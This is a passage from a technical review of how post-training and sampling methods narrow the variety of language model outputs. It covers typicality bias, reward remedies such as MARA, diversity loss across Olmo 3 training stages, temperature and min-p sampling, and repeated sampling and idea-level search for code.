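The bias looks real, but these numbers don't show how much narrowing it causes. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the test used the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. γ would then be about 1.03 with β = 0.1, which is hardly any sharpening, but nearly 3.9 with β = 0.001. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on settings that the HelpSteer test doesn't measure.

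Matching pairs on correctness may also leave real differences in quality. Clear writing tends to be more predictable and more helpful than muddled writing, so part of the estimated α could be a reasonable preference for clarity. The account covers only the part of post-training that relies on preferences. A program that checks whether a kernel gives the right output doesn't score code higher for being familiar.

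### Correcting the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward so that all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. For each batch of sampled answers, the developer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks an anchor z, the good answer with the highest probability under the starting model. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards. Every answer y at or above it receives

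R(z) + β[ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

In the formula for π*, the last term contributes a factor of 1/π_ref(y), which cancels the π_ref(y) already there. In the earlier example with three answers, if β = 0.1 and the anchor's reward is 1, the 50% answer keeps a reward of 1, the 30% answer gets 1.05 and the 20% answer gets 1.09. These small increases make all three equally likely. MARA in effect reverses typicality bias by setting α to −β among the good answers. This makes γ zero, so the base model's probabilities no longer make some good answers more likely than others.

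In many MARA runs on the task of outputting 1 or 2, the model learned to give both answers about equally often while keeping the reward high. Results on more realistic tasks were mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model on open-ended requests and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave. The two versions of MARA averaged 4.6 and 4.1, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for two ordinary methods, with standard errors of about 0.25. Both versions also earned higher rewards from a separate reward model. But MARA's answers were no more varied than those from ordinary training when measured by embedding distance.

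In two drug-discovery tasks, MARA found 3% to 4% more unique high-scoring molecules than a leading method at the lower of two score thresholds, and 11% to 12% more at the higher one. These results varied a lot between runs. The number of structurally distinct groups of molecules hardly changed overall, but in one case fell from 67 to 59.

This is roughly what we would expect from the formula, because MARA equalises the probabilities of individual answers regardless of the principles behind them. If 1,000 good kernels share one principle and ten share another, giving all 1,010 the same probability still puts 99% of the total on the first principle.

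### Where in post-training the variety disappears

The formulas above concern rewards and preferences, but post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much each stage contributes to this narrowing by following three training paths from the same seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model.

The Think models learn to reason at length before answering. Their supervised training used about 2.3 million demonstrations written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly. Their supervised training started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint and added about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both kinds of model were then trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and then with rewards from automatic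 checks. RL-Zero skipped supervised training and preference optimisation and applied rewards directly to the base model.

The table gives the average change in diversity over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity as the mean cosine distance between embeddings.

| Training path | Supervised stage | Preference stage | Reward stage | Diversity left |
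|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think models' loss of diversity happened before any training on preferences or rewards, so typicality bias in Olmo's own preference data can't explain it. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the models' two teachers caused the loss. A model that learns to imitate two similar sources will reproduce their narrow range, which leaves little diversity for a preference stage to remove. Results from the Instruct models support this explanation, since training on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think model had lost. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they include reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Both paths also end with about a third of the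 original diversity, so the broader demonstrations delayed the loss but didn't prevent it.

RL-Zero kept far more variety than the experiment with 1 and 2 would suggest, perhaps partly because the training changed the model less. RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, close to the base model's 56%, while the Think model solved 93%. The type of reward also made a difference. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and models rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%.

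Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, and losing those doesn't hurt a search. Karouzos and colleagues recalculated the loss using only correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, and on mathematics 57% to 64%. On two sets of short Python problems, 38% remained in one and less than 10% in the other. By that measure, most of the apparent narrowing in code came from eliminating bugs. But when they compared the structure of the programs instead of the embeddings, the Think model's correct solutions were still much more alike than the base model's. The structural comparison is more informative for a search loop, because solutions to the same task have similar embeddings anyway.

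### Elias in the lighthouse

A study of short stories suggests that the answers a model gives most often are not simply the most common ones in its training text. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models from different developers simple prompts such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Half the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character named Elias.

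These words are rare in books. The name Elias appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The rate was 4.0 in the fiction from Olmo 3's first stage of training and 52.7 in the stories from its post-training data, still far below the rate in the output. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.9%, contained any of the 11 words. The share was higher in the later, smaller datasets, rising from 3.0% in the supervised stage to 8.0% in the preference stage and 10.9% in the reward stage. Even so, a model that copied its training mixture would write such a story at most about one time in ten.

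Sharpening could account for part of this gap if the other stories are scattered, because an answer with a 5% probability can be the most likely one when no other exceeds 1%. The post-training stories do range widely, and include fan fiction about cartoons and games, crude humour and adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but haven't tested, that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult themes, which would remove many of the alternatives and leave the harmless lighthouse keeper. Sampling stories from the Olmo base model and from each later stage would show when lighthouse stories become dominant.

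The finding means that engineers cannot reliably predict what a model will propose from how often a technique appears in public code. A few thousand examples in the later stages of training may affect its proposals more than millions of documents in the first stage.

### When answers are too varied

Some models' outputs are too varied, though the accounts above all try to explain why outputs are too narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares a model with the population it is supposed to imitate. It uses the collision probability, which is the chance that two answers match or, for longer texts, their average similarity. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the population's. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is more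 varied than they are.

Suppose a developer repeats a fine-tuning run many times with fresh data. Let p be the population's probabilities, C(p) its collision probability and b the average error in the model's probabilities. Skobelev and colleagues show that the expected collision ratio for the next token is

1 + [variance between runs + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b] / C(p)

The variance and the squared error can only push the ratio up, towards mode collapse. The last term is negative when the model puts too little probability on the population's common answers, and it can outweigh the other two. Supervised fine-tuning on limited data can therefore push the ratio either up or down. The difference between the two collision probabilities is provably at most the square root of the KL divergence from the population to the model, so a model that fits the population closely must have about the right amount of variety.

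In one study, small networks that learned an artificial language from scratch produced output that was too varied when they had the least training data and mostly too narrow when they had more. The study also tested four existing chat models on questions from three social surveys. Three started with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. The fourth started close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning made it worse, raising its ratio to as much as 2.2. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey.

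On programming problems, two Qwen models started out more varied than human programmers and two Gemma models less varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four closer to 1, the human level. The Qwen results are the study's clearest case of excess variety in real language models, but some of that variety may come from bugs, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs had all passed the tests. The Qwen models also showed the excess before Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned them, so it isn't evidence that fine-tuning caused it.

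The study does rule out the idea that supervised fine-tuning always narrows a model, which fits well with the Olmo results. A model trained on demonstrations moves towards their level of variety, so if two narrow teachers wrote them, fitting them closely produces a narrow model. The finding is compatible with the reward-based accounts. Skobelev and colleagues split the gap between a reward-trained model and people into a part that more data can remove and a part that comes from the objective and remains however much data the developer collects. Typicality bias and the exponential effect of small reward gaps both belong to the second part.

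### What remains in the weights

Reward training can make an answer too unlikely for any search to draw without reducing its probability to zero, for example by making it 10⁴³ times less likely than its rival. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the optimum π* does too, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. That conclusion is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero.

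Diversity lost to typicality bias is the most recoverable. The bias raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ, which preserves their order, and raising the result to the power 1/γ would restore them, at least among equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that post-trained models keep much of the base model's diversity, and propose recovering it with verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers with a probability for each. When correct answers receive equal rewards, training in theory preserves the ratios between their probabilities. Unequal rewards can make an answer much less likely, but the formula applies separately to each prompt. A kernel design that almost never appears after "make this faster" may be quite likely after a prompt that names its memory layout, because the new prompt also changes π_ref.

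The results on the supervised stage are less encouraging. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods applied after training can't solve the problem alone. They base this on an experiment in which they made the Think models answer without reasoning first, which lowered accuracy and, they write, recovered no diversity. But in their own figures, the finished Think model became clearly more varied without reasoning on three summarisation tasks. On one of them it went from 33% to 79% of the base model's diversity, though the summaries were much worse. Turning off reasoning is also very different from asking for another approach, so the experiment provides little evidence about prompts that ask for one. The Instruct models did regain diversity, but that doesn't show whether prompting could recover it, since the new examples may have taught it again.

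*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) provides more direct evidence. When asked to choose evenly among several options, the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the favourite was more than a million times as likely as an alternative, yet the same models could describe the even distribution correctly. The information was still in the weights, but drawing one answer at a time didn't reveal it. However, describing an even choice among simple options is much easier than writing a correct kernel of an unfamiliar kind, and a model may be able to name a design that it can no longer reliably build.

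## Why more random sampling recovers little

Raising the temperature is usually the first remedy people try when a model repeats itself, because it only requires changing one setting, with no retraining. If typicality bias sharpens a model's answers as a temperature of 1/5 would, a temperature of 5 should undo it. But models write nonsense well below that setting, because a higher temperature also raises the probability of the thousands of tokens that make no sense at that point in the text.

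Suppose that at one step in writing a kernel, ten tokens could lead to working code. The model gives one of them a probability of 90% and the other nine 1% each. It spreads the last 1% evenly over 10,000 tokens that would break the program.

| Temperature | Favourite valid token | Each of the nine rare valid tokens | All invalid tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 76% | 1.8% | 8% |
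| 1.5 | 40% | 2.0% | 43% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.8% | 84% |

Raising the temperature lowers the probability of the most likely token, but a growing share of that probability goes to invalid tokens because there are so many of them. No temperature gives a rare valid token more than about 2.1%, and at T = 2 it is less likely than at T = 1. The chance of at least one invalid token also grows with the length of the text. Over ten steps like this one, 90% of outputs contain no invalid token at T = 1, 42% at T = 1.2 and less than 1% at T = 1.5.

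### Order and shape

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this conflict in 14 models. They define validity as the total probability a model gives to valid outputs. Diversity is the effective number of valid outputs divided by the total number of valid outputs, so it equals 1 when all of them are equally likely. For example, a request for a random US state has 50 valid answers. A model that always names a real state has a validity of 1, but if its effective number of states is 5, its diversity is 0.1.

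They trace the conflict to poor order calibration and poor shape calibration in the model's probabilities. A model has good order calibration if it ranks every valid next token at least as high as every invalid one. It has good shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid outputs that begin with it. The model in the kernel example has perfect order calibration but poor shape calibration, with too much probability on one valid token and a long tail of invalid ones.

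Real models also rank some good tokens below bad ones. In one test, Banayeeanzade and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B write short stories beginning with "In". They forced a different next token for each story, let the model finish with its most likely tokens, and had a judge model score the result. The top-ranked token, "2045", led to a good story, and the token at rank 208 led to "Ineeded to write a story". But two lower-ranked tokens led to stories that scored 10 out of 10. The token at rank 507 led to one beginning "Inebriated by the scent of rain", and the token at rank 35,007 led to one set in Darth Vader's castle.

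A sampler that keeps only the top-ranked tokens must therefore either lose good continuations or let in bad ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeated the test on other open-ended requests, over three consecutive tokens. They found this trade-off even with the best possible cutoff, and the trade-off got worse with each token. But the judge agreed with people in only 81% of cases, and its mistakes would make valid and invalid tokens look more mixed than they are.

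### How small losses compound

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that these losses multiply as the text gets longer. Their first theorem concerns recall, the share of valid outputs that a sampler can still reach after discarding low-ranked tokens. It applies when a text has m hard steps, where excluding nearly all the invalid tokens also excludes some of the valid continuations. Let δ be the share of invalid outputs the user will accept. At a hard step, keeping the loss of precision (the share of retained tokens that are valid) to η or less costs at least ρ in recall, with both losses measured as negative logarithms. When the bracket below is positive,

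recall ≤ exp(−ρ[m + ln(1 − δ)/η])

Suppose that at each hard step, any cutoff either excludes at least 20% of the valid continuations or keeps a set of tokens of which more than 5% are invalid. If 90% of outputs must be valid, the sampler can let in that many invalid tokens at no more than two steps, because 0.95³ is already below 0.9. With 20 hard steps, the other 18 each exclude at least 20% of the valid continuations, so the sampler can reach at most 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of the valid outputs. With 50 hard steps, the limit is about 0.002%.

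This theorem assumes that the sampler draws evenly from the tokens it keeps. Real samplers draw likelier tokens more often, so they can keep many unlikely tokens with little loss of validity. Ordinary sampling at T = 1 discards no tokens, so its recall is 100%, but most valid outputs are too unlikely to appear in practice.

A second theorem covers the case where every valid token ranks above every invalid one. It assumes that probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. A higher temperature makes them fall more slowly, but it also gives invalid tokens more probability. Suppose every step has ten valid tokens and 95% of outputs must be valid. Each token can then be at most 74% as likely as the one ranked above it, so the effective number of choices is at most 7.4 out of ten. Diversity is therefore at most 0.739¹⁰, or about 5%, over ten steps and at most 0.24% over 20.

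These are shares of a rapidly growing total. Ten steps with ten valid tokens each allow ten billion valid outputs, and 5% of that is 500 million. The theorem explains why a model covers so little of the design space, but not why it would keep returning to two or three principles. It also counts every distinct text separately, so two kernels that differ only in variable names count as two outputs.

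### Tests on real models

Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured validity and diversity exactly by using tasks whose valid answers they could list. When they asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for two, three or four random digits, the trade-off between validity and diversity was steeper for longer sequences. Higher temperatures made rare sequences more likely but also increased the share of invalid outputs.

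The results for US states are more encouraging. Banayeeanzade and colleagues set a cutoff for Llama 3.1 8B that kept as many of the top-ranked tokens at each step as there were valid ones, without using information about which tokens were valid. With the right temperature, this gave perfect validity and diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and ordinary filters failed only because they cut the ranking in the wrong place. The same cutoff fell short when the model had to choose random digits whose sum met a condition. Writing a program is more like the digit task, because whether one choice works depends on the others. On a single coding problem, correct and incorrect programs were mixed throughout the model's ranking.

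Across nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, the best available trade-off between precision and recall improved only slightly with model size. When 80% of the retained tokens had to be valid, recall stayed low and didn't rise steadily with size. These averages cover only three requests and positions in the text, so differences between neighbouring sizes mean little. More recent commercial models have the same problem. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it nearly always answered "Valparaíso, Chile".

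They also tested how much variety a sampler could gain by knowing which tokens were valid. Their oracle restricted only the first two tokens of each output, choosing them from tokens the judge had approved. The table compares it with ordinary samplers, each at its most diverse setting that kept validity at or above 80%.

| Sampler | What it keeps | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Tokens judged valid, for two steps | 0.40 |
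| Top-k | A fixed number of top tokens | 0.33 |
| Min-p | Tokens above a share of the top token's probability | 0.29 |
| Top-p | Top tokens up to a fixed total probability | 0.25 |
| No filter | Everything | 0.25 |

The results varied by 0.11 to 0.15 around these averages, so the ranking is uncertain. The oracle also seems to have picked among the approved tokens with equal probability, which would correct the shape of the probability distribution as well as the order of the tokens. Still, changing two tokens appears to have been enough to change the rest of the text.

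### The dispute over min-p

Min-p is a filter meant to make high temperatures usable. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a cutoff that depends on how confident the model is. After the temperature has flattened the probabilities, min-p keeps a token only if

p(token) ≥ p_base × p_max

Here p_max is the probability of the top token, and p_base is a constant, usually between 0.05 and 0.1. In one example, the model completes a sentence that says a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowers the probability of "light" from 98.3% to 34.4% and raises "water" from 0.1% to 3.4%. With p_base at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.1 × 34.4% = 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain. In a fight scene where the top token has a probability of 11.9%, the cutoff falls to about 1.2% and many more continuations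 remain.

At any given temperature, a filter like min-p can only reduce the variety of the next token, so any gain in diversity has to come from the higher temperature it makes tolerable. On school mathematics problems at T = 0.7, Mistral 7B scored 35% with min-p and 36% with top-p. At T = 1.5, it scored 18% with min-p and less than 1% with top-p. Min-p therefore reduced the loss of accuracy at the higher temperature, but the model still lost about half of its score.

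Nguyen and colleagues also claimed that people found stories generated with min-p better and more diverse. Their 54 participants rated sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and found that the original analysis had left out the scores for sampling without a filter, which were a third of the total. It had also combined all the settings in one statistical test, including settings where top-p kept so few tokens that its stories scored about 2 out of 10 for diversity.

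The reanalysis compared min-p with the other two samplers 12 times at the settings meant for high diversity. Five comparisons favoured min-p at the usual significance level, but only one did after correcting for the number of tests. At T = 1, the average diversity score was 7.7 both with min-p and with no filter.

Nguyen and colleagues later added the missing scores and ran a second study, which they say supports their claim. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p led in the second study only at settings where its own ratings were lower than at other settings. Min-p could still have a small benefit, since all 12 differences in the first study favoured it. But each diversity score in the first study came from a single set of three stories, which is very little evidence for judging a sampler.

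This dispute affects how to read the Hivemind study, in which Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, with p_base at 0.1 and the temperature at 2. Fewer pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.9, but 81% were still above 0.7. An earlier version of their paper concluded that the remedy had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampler is no evidence about other remedies available at the time, such as a different prompt, and that Jiang and colleagues hadn't tested any change to training. They also found that 54% to 61% of pairs with different ideas exceed 0.7, so the 81% overstates the repetition.

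These objections are sound, and the current version of the Hivemind paper makes a milder claim, that training is one part of the solution alongside sampling. The min-p result is still evidence against high temperatures as a remedy, because much of the similarity remained at twice the original temperature.

### Repetition within one text

Collapse can also develop inside a single long output. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, treat writing as a path through a space with many dimensions. Each point on the path is the model's full list of log-probabilities for the next token. To measure how widely the path roams, they use its correlation dimension, d. If C(ε) is the fraction of pairs of points that lie within a distance ε of each other, then for small ε

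C(ε) ∝ ε^d

A path that keeps going round a circle has a dimension of 1, however many dimensions the space has. Du and Tanaka-Ishii argue that repetitive text is a sign that the model's path is trapped in a similar way, because what the model has already written makes similar text more likely, until the path can't leave a small region.

In one test, Qwen3-4B-Base continued a passage about the philosopher Heidegger while the temperature was adjusted at each step to hold the entropy of the next token constant. At an entropy of 2.0, equivalent to about 7.4 equally likely tokens, exact loops were less common, but the dimension still fell as the text reused templates and restated the same ideas.

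One remedy weakens the most persistent patterns in the internal values that the model stores as it writes. At a temperature of 0.7, it raised the share of texts that avoided collapse from 8% to 56%. Without the remedy, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 also increased this share among texts of 4,000 tokens, from 6% to 55%.

A search loop usually has a different problem, because fifty kernels can all be free of repetitive text and still rely on the same principle. The geometric account may matter more for an agent that develops many candidates in one long context, but Du and Tanaka-Ishii haven't tested code generation.

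### Spreading the draws evenly

*Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) describes DAST, a sampling method that avoids the conflict between diversity and validity by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged. DAST builds on arithmetic sampling, which can be pictured as a wheel with one arc per token and larger arcs for likelier tokens. Ordinary sampling spins a separate pointer for each output, while arithmetic sampling spaces the pointers evenly and spins them together, so the pointers for three outputs land a third of a turn apart. Each output has the same distribution as in ordinary sampling, but the outputs are less likely to repeat one another. DAST also places tokens with similar meanings side by side, so "Christmas" and "christmas" are less likely to appear as separate answers.

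The claim of no trade-off holds, but DAST's gain is small. Sato tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on questions such as what people usually do before leaving for work. With three answers per question, DAST covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more of the popular human answers than independent sampling did. Reordering the tokens accounted for at most 0.33 points of that gain.

DAST can do little to help find a rare family of candidates, because it doesn't change the average number of members drawn. If a family has a probability of 0.001 per draw, 200 draws yield 0.2 members on average. The chance of getting at least one therefore can't exceed 20%, however the draws are spaced, and independent draws already give an 18% chance.

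Sato also proves that DAST is certain to produce any particular text of probability P after 1/P draws. Whole programs would require too many draws for this to be practical. Even if every token in a thousand-token kernel had a probability of 0.9, the guarantee would require more than 10⁴⁵ draws.

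## Repeated sampling of code and other checkable solutions

The simplest way to search with a language model is to give it the same prompt many times and keep any answer that passes a check. The results of the check don't go back into the prompt, so they can't make later answers less varied. Programming suits this approach because a computer can run each program against test cases. But if the model's usual idea for a problem is wrong, another hundred programs based on that idea will probably fail too.

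### Success within k attempts

The standard measure for this kind of search is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k draws passes, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on a single draw, and there are N problems, then

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Each term is the same formula that gives the chance of reaching a rare family of candidates. Two invented problems show how much pass@1 can hide:

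| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 79.9% | 0.1% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Model B | 70% | 10% | 40% | 83% | 100% |

With repeated sampling, a model with a much lower pass@1 can overtake one with a higher pass@1. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three problems. One model solves them 0.1%, 70% and 90% of the time, and another solves them 5%, 10% and 25% of the time. The first has a pass@1 of 53% and the second only 13%, but with 20 draws per problem, the second solves about 84% of the problems on average and the first about 67%.

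Nobody knows the true pᵢ, so testers draw n programs, count the c that pass and estimate pass@k from those. Putting c/n into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows. The usual estimate is instead the chance that k programs picked from the n include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in ten draws, the formula gives a pass@5 of 50%, while the simpler calculation gives 41%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimate assumes independent draws from one prompt, which a search loop doesn't provide.

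The ranking of real models can also change as k grows. Wang and colleagues compared three base models with versions trained to follow instructions. On two sets of short Python problems, the base models had a lower pass@1 but often matched or beat the trained versions when given enough samples. On harder contest problems, this happened with only one of the three pairs.

### Correct programs that look alike

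In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared model-written programs with human ones on 100 of the easiest problems from the contest site Codeforces. For each problem, they took 20 correct human programs and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet write programs until each model had at least 20 correct ones. A plagiarism detector found no overlap among the human programs for any problem, but a great deal among programs written by the same model.

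Some of that contrast comes from the twenty people's different coding styles, not from different ideas. Variety in algorithms is more relevant to a search. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label the algorithms in each correct program, the models' programs also covered a narrower range than the human ones.

GPT-4's programs generally ran faster and used less memory than the human programs, so its narrowness would help someone who needs one good program. Claude 3 Sonnet's programs were also very similar to each other, but less efficient than the human ones, so a model can evidently settle on a poor approach as easily as a good one. Even for GPT-4, average efficiency is a poor guide to the fastest program a search could find, which may be of a kind the model rarely writes.

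Changing the temperature between 0.5 and 1, or top-p between 0.9 and 1, left most of the gap in variety. Wu and colleagues conclude that simple changes to sampling and prompts aren't enough, but for code they compared prompts only on accuracy. Their evidence about prompts and variety comes from book reviews. With a plain prompt, Llama 2's chat model wrote almost uniformly positive reviews for 82.1% of books. Telling it to write as a particular person reduced this to 58.1%, still far above the 2.8% for human reviewers.

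### Searching over ideas first

Wang and colleagues suspected that repeated sampling fails because it produces programs that differ in their details but share the same idea. They tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 75 contest problems that it sometimes solved. The model wrote five solution sketches per problem, then 25 programs from each sketch. Most sketches led to programs that nearly all passed or nearly all failed, so success depended mostly on the sketch. In a separate test, even a ten-token description of a working solution raised the model's accuracy considerably.

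Their search method, PlanSearch, therefore varies the ideas before the model writes any code:

1. The model lists observations about the problem, usually three to six.
2. The software forms every combination of up to two observations, including the empty one, so four observations give 11 combinations.
3. The model derives new observations from each combination, and the software combines these in the same way.
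4. For each resulting combination, the model writes a solution in words, then another on the assumption that the first is wrong.
5. The model turns each solution into pseudocode and then into Python.

This typically produces 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations may be false, but the tests reject any programs that fail as a result. A simpler method, IdeaSearch, has the model describe one solution in words and then implement it in a separate call.

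The table shows the percentage of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. Wang and colleagues used only problems published between May and September 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

| Model | One draw | 200 ordinary draws | 200 with IdeaSearch | 200 with PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
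| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most. It looked clearly worse than GPT-4o with ordinary sampling, but it could solve more of the problems once the search led it to different ideas.

PlanSearch uses about six times as many tokens per program as ordinary sampling, and overtakes it only when at least 10,000 tokens are available for each problem. It also often lowers pass@1, because spreading the draws over more ideas makes each idea less likely. Only the prompts for the two new methods urged the model to be creative and go beyond its intuition, so some of the gain may come from that instruction.

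Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether pairs of programs used the same idea. Combinations of model and method with a larger share of differing pairs gained more from drawing 200 programs instead of one. This supports their explanation, but part of the correlation could come from how difficult the problems were for each model. A model that solves most problems on its first try has little left to gain, and its programs may be alike because they are correct.

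The reasoning model o1-mini gained almost nothing from PlanSearch. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model already solved over 90% of the problems with ordinary sampling, or because adding one search method to another brings diminishing returns. One nearly saturated test can't distinguish between these explanations. The large gains were therefore shown only for models from 2024 that didn't reason at length before writing code.

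### Comparing solutions before they are finished

Later work looks for variety while the model is still reasoning. A search can branch at this stage and keep the branches that seem to lead to different solutions, but it has to recognise them first. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, show that ordinary text embeddings do this badly. They used 204 problems from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each problem had at least four kinds of solution. The embeddings of Qwen3-8B's responses to the same problem had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. A pair with the same kind of solution was more similar than a pair with different kinds only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

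Answer probing interrupts the reasoning, adds words such as "The final answer is" and lets the model complete the sentence. The search then represents each branch by the average of the model's internal values while it writes that answer. On finished responses, the equivalent measure ranked pairs correctly 92% of the time. The search also uses the answer's perplexity, which is low when the model gives the answer confidently. It keeps branches one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of

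(1 − α)/perplexity − α × (greatest similarity to a branch already kept)

The constant α sets the weight given to difference relative to confidence. Fang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem from two models. The table compares their method with ordinary sampling and with GuidedSampling, another 2026 method, which varies the prompt.

| Method, on the Game of 24 | Qwen3-8B: kinds found | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | GPT-OSS-120B: kinds found | GPT-OSS-120B: accuracy |
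|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, T = 1 | 61.8% | 95.6% | 62.1% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary sampling, T = 1.5 | 62.5% | 92.9% | 67.0% | 90.3% |
| GuidedSampling | 63.8% | 92.4% | 64.3% | 88.8% |
| Answer probing | 69.1% | 94.5% | 69.3% | 90.5% |

Answer probing found the most kinds of solution but slightly reduced accuracy. For GPT-OSS-120B, a higher temperature achieved much of the same gain in variety. On a task closer to engineering, the models wrote tests for existing code. Answer probing raised the share of the code's branches that the tests exercised from 59.0% to 62.3% for Qwen and from 72.0% to 74.3% for GPT-OSS.

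The method took 1.46 times as long as ordinary sampling on the Game of 24 with Qwen, but it still found more kinds of solutions than ordinary sampling did with the same number of tokens. However, it uses the model's confidence to choose branches, which could make it less likely to choose an unfamiliar approach that works. These tasks also measure how many known kinds of solutions the model finds, so they don't show whether answer probing helps with problems the model can't yet solve.

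### Fewer correct solutions after reinforcement learning

A model that always gives the same correct answer has a perfect pass@k for every k. That is fine if the user needs only one correct program, but someone searching for the fastest kernel needs different correct programs to compare. D'Aliberti and colleagues used their benchmark ModeBench to study how reinforcement learning on checked answers affects the variety of a model's correct answers.

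ModeBench has five kinds of task, in which the model colours a graph, combines numbers to reach a target, writes a one-line Python function that returns a factor of each input, chooses the steps to solve an equation, or picks ingredients that meet nutritional limits. What counts as a different solution depends on the task. Two Python functions that return the same factors count as the same solution even if they use different methods, so the Python results measure only how varied the outputs are.

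They trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 384 problems per task and tested them on 128 others. With Dr. GRPO, a common training method, accuracy per draw rose for every model on every task. Variety generally fell. For the largest model, the chance that two correct answers differed fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of five tasks and three training methods. This model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

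d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss to the feedback effect in which training on sampled answers favours whichever correct solution is already common. Dr. GRPO draws a group of answers, here 16, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A solution with a probability of 1% has only a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16, so training rarely reinforces it directly. In their idealised model, two correct solutions with probabilities a and b drift apart at a rate given by

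change in ln(a/b) ∝ (a − b)(1 − P)

where P is the total probability of a correct answer. The larger the common solution's lead, the faster the ratio grows, until the model makes few mistakes and the (1 − P) term slows the process. Suppose a model starts by giving one correct solution 30% of the time, another 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. By the time its accuracy reaches 95%, the ratio between the two solutions has grown from 3 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The chance that two correct answers differ falls from 0.38 to 0.15.

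When a model loses variety, it can also solve fewer problems. After training with Dr. GRPO, one model was tested on six standard mathematics tests, which check only the final number. Its pass@32 fell from 87.5% to 76.7% on one test and from 62.8% to 54.6% on another, fell slightly on two more, and rose slightly on the remaining two.

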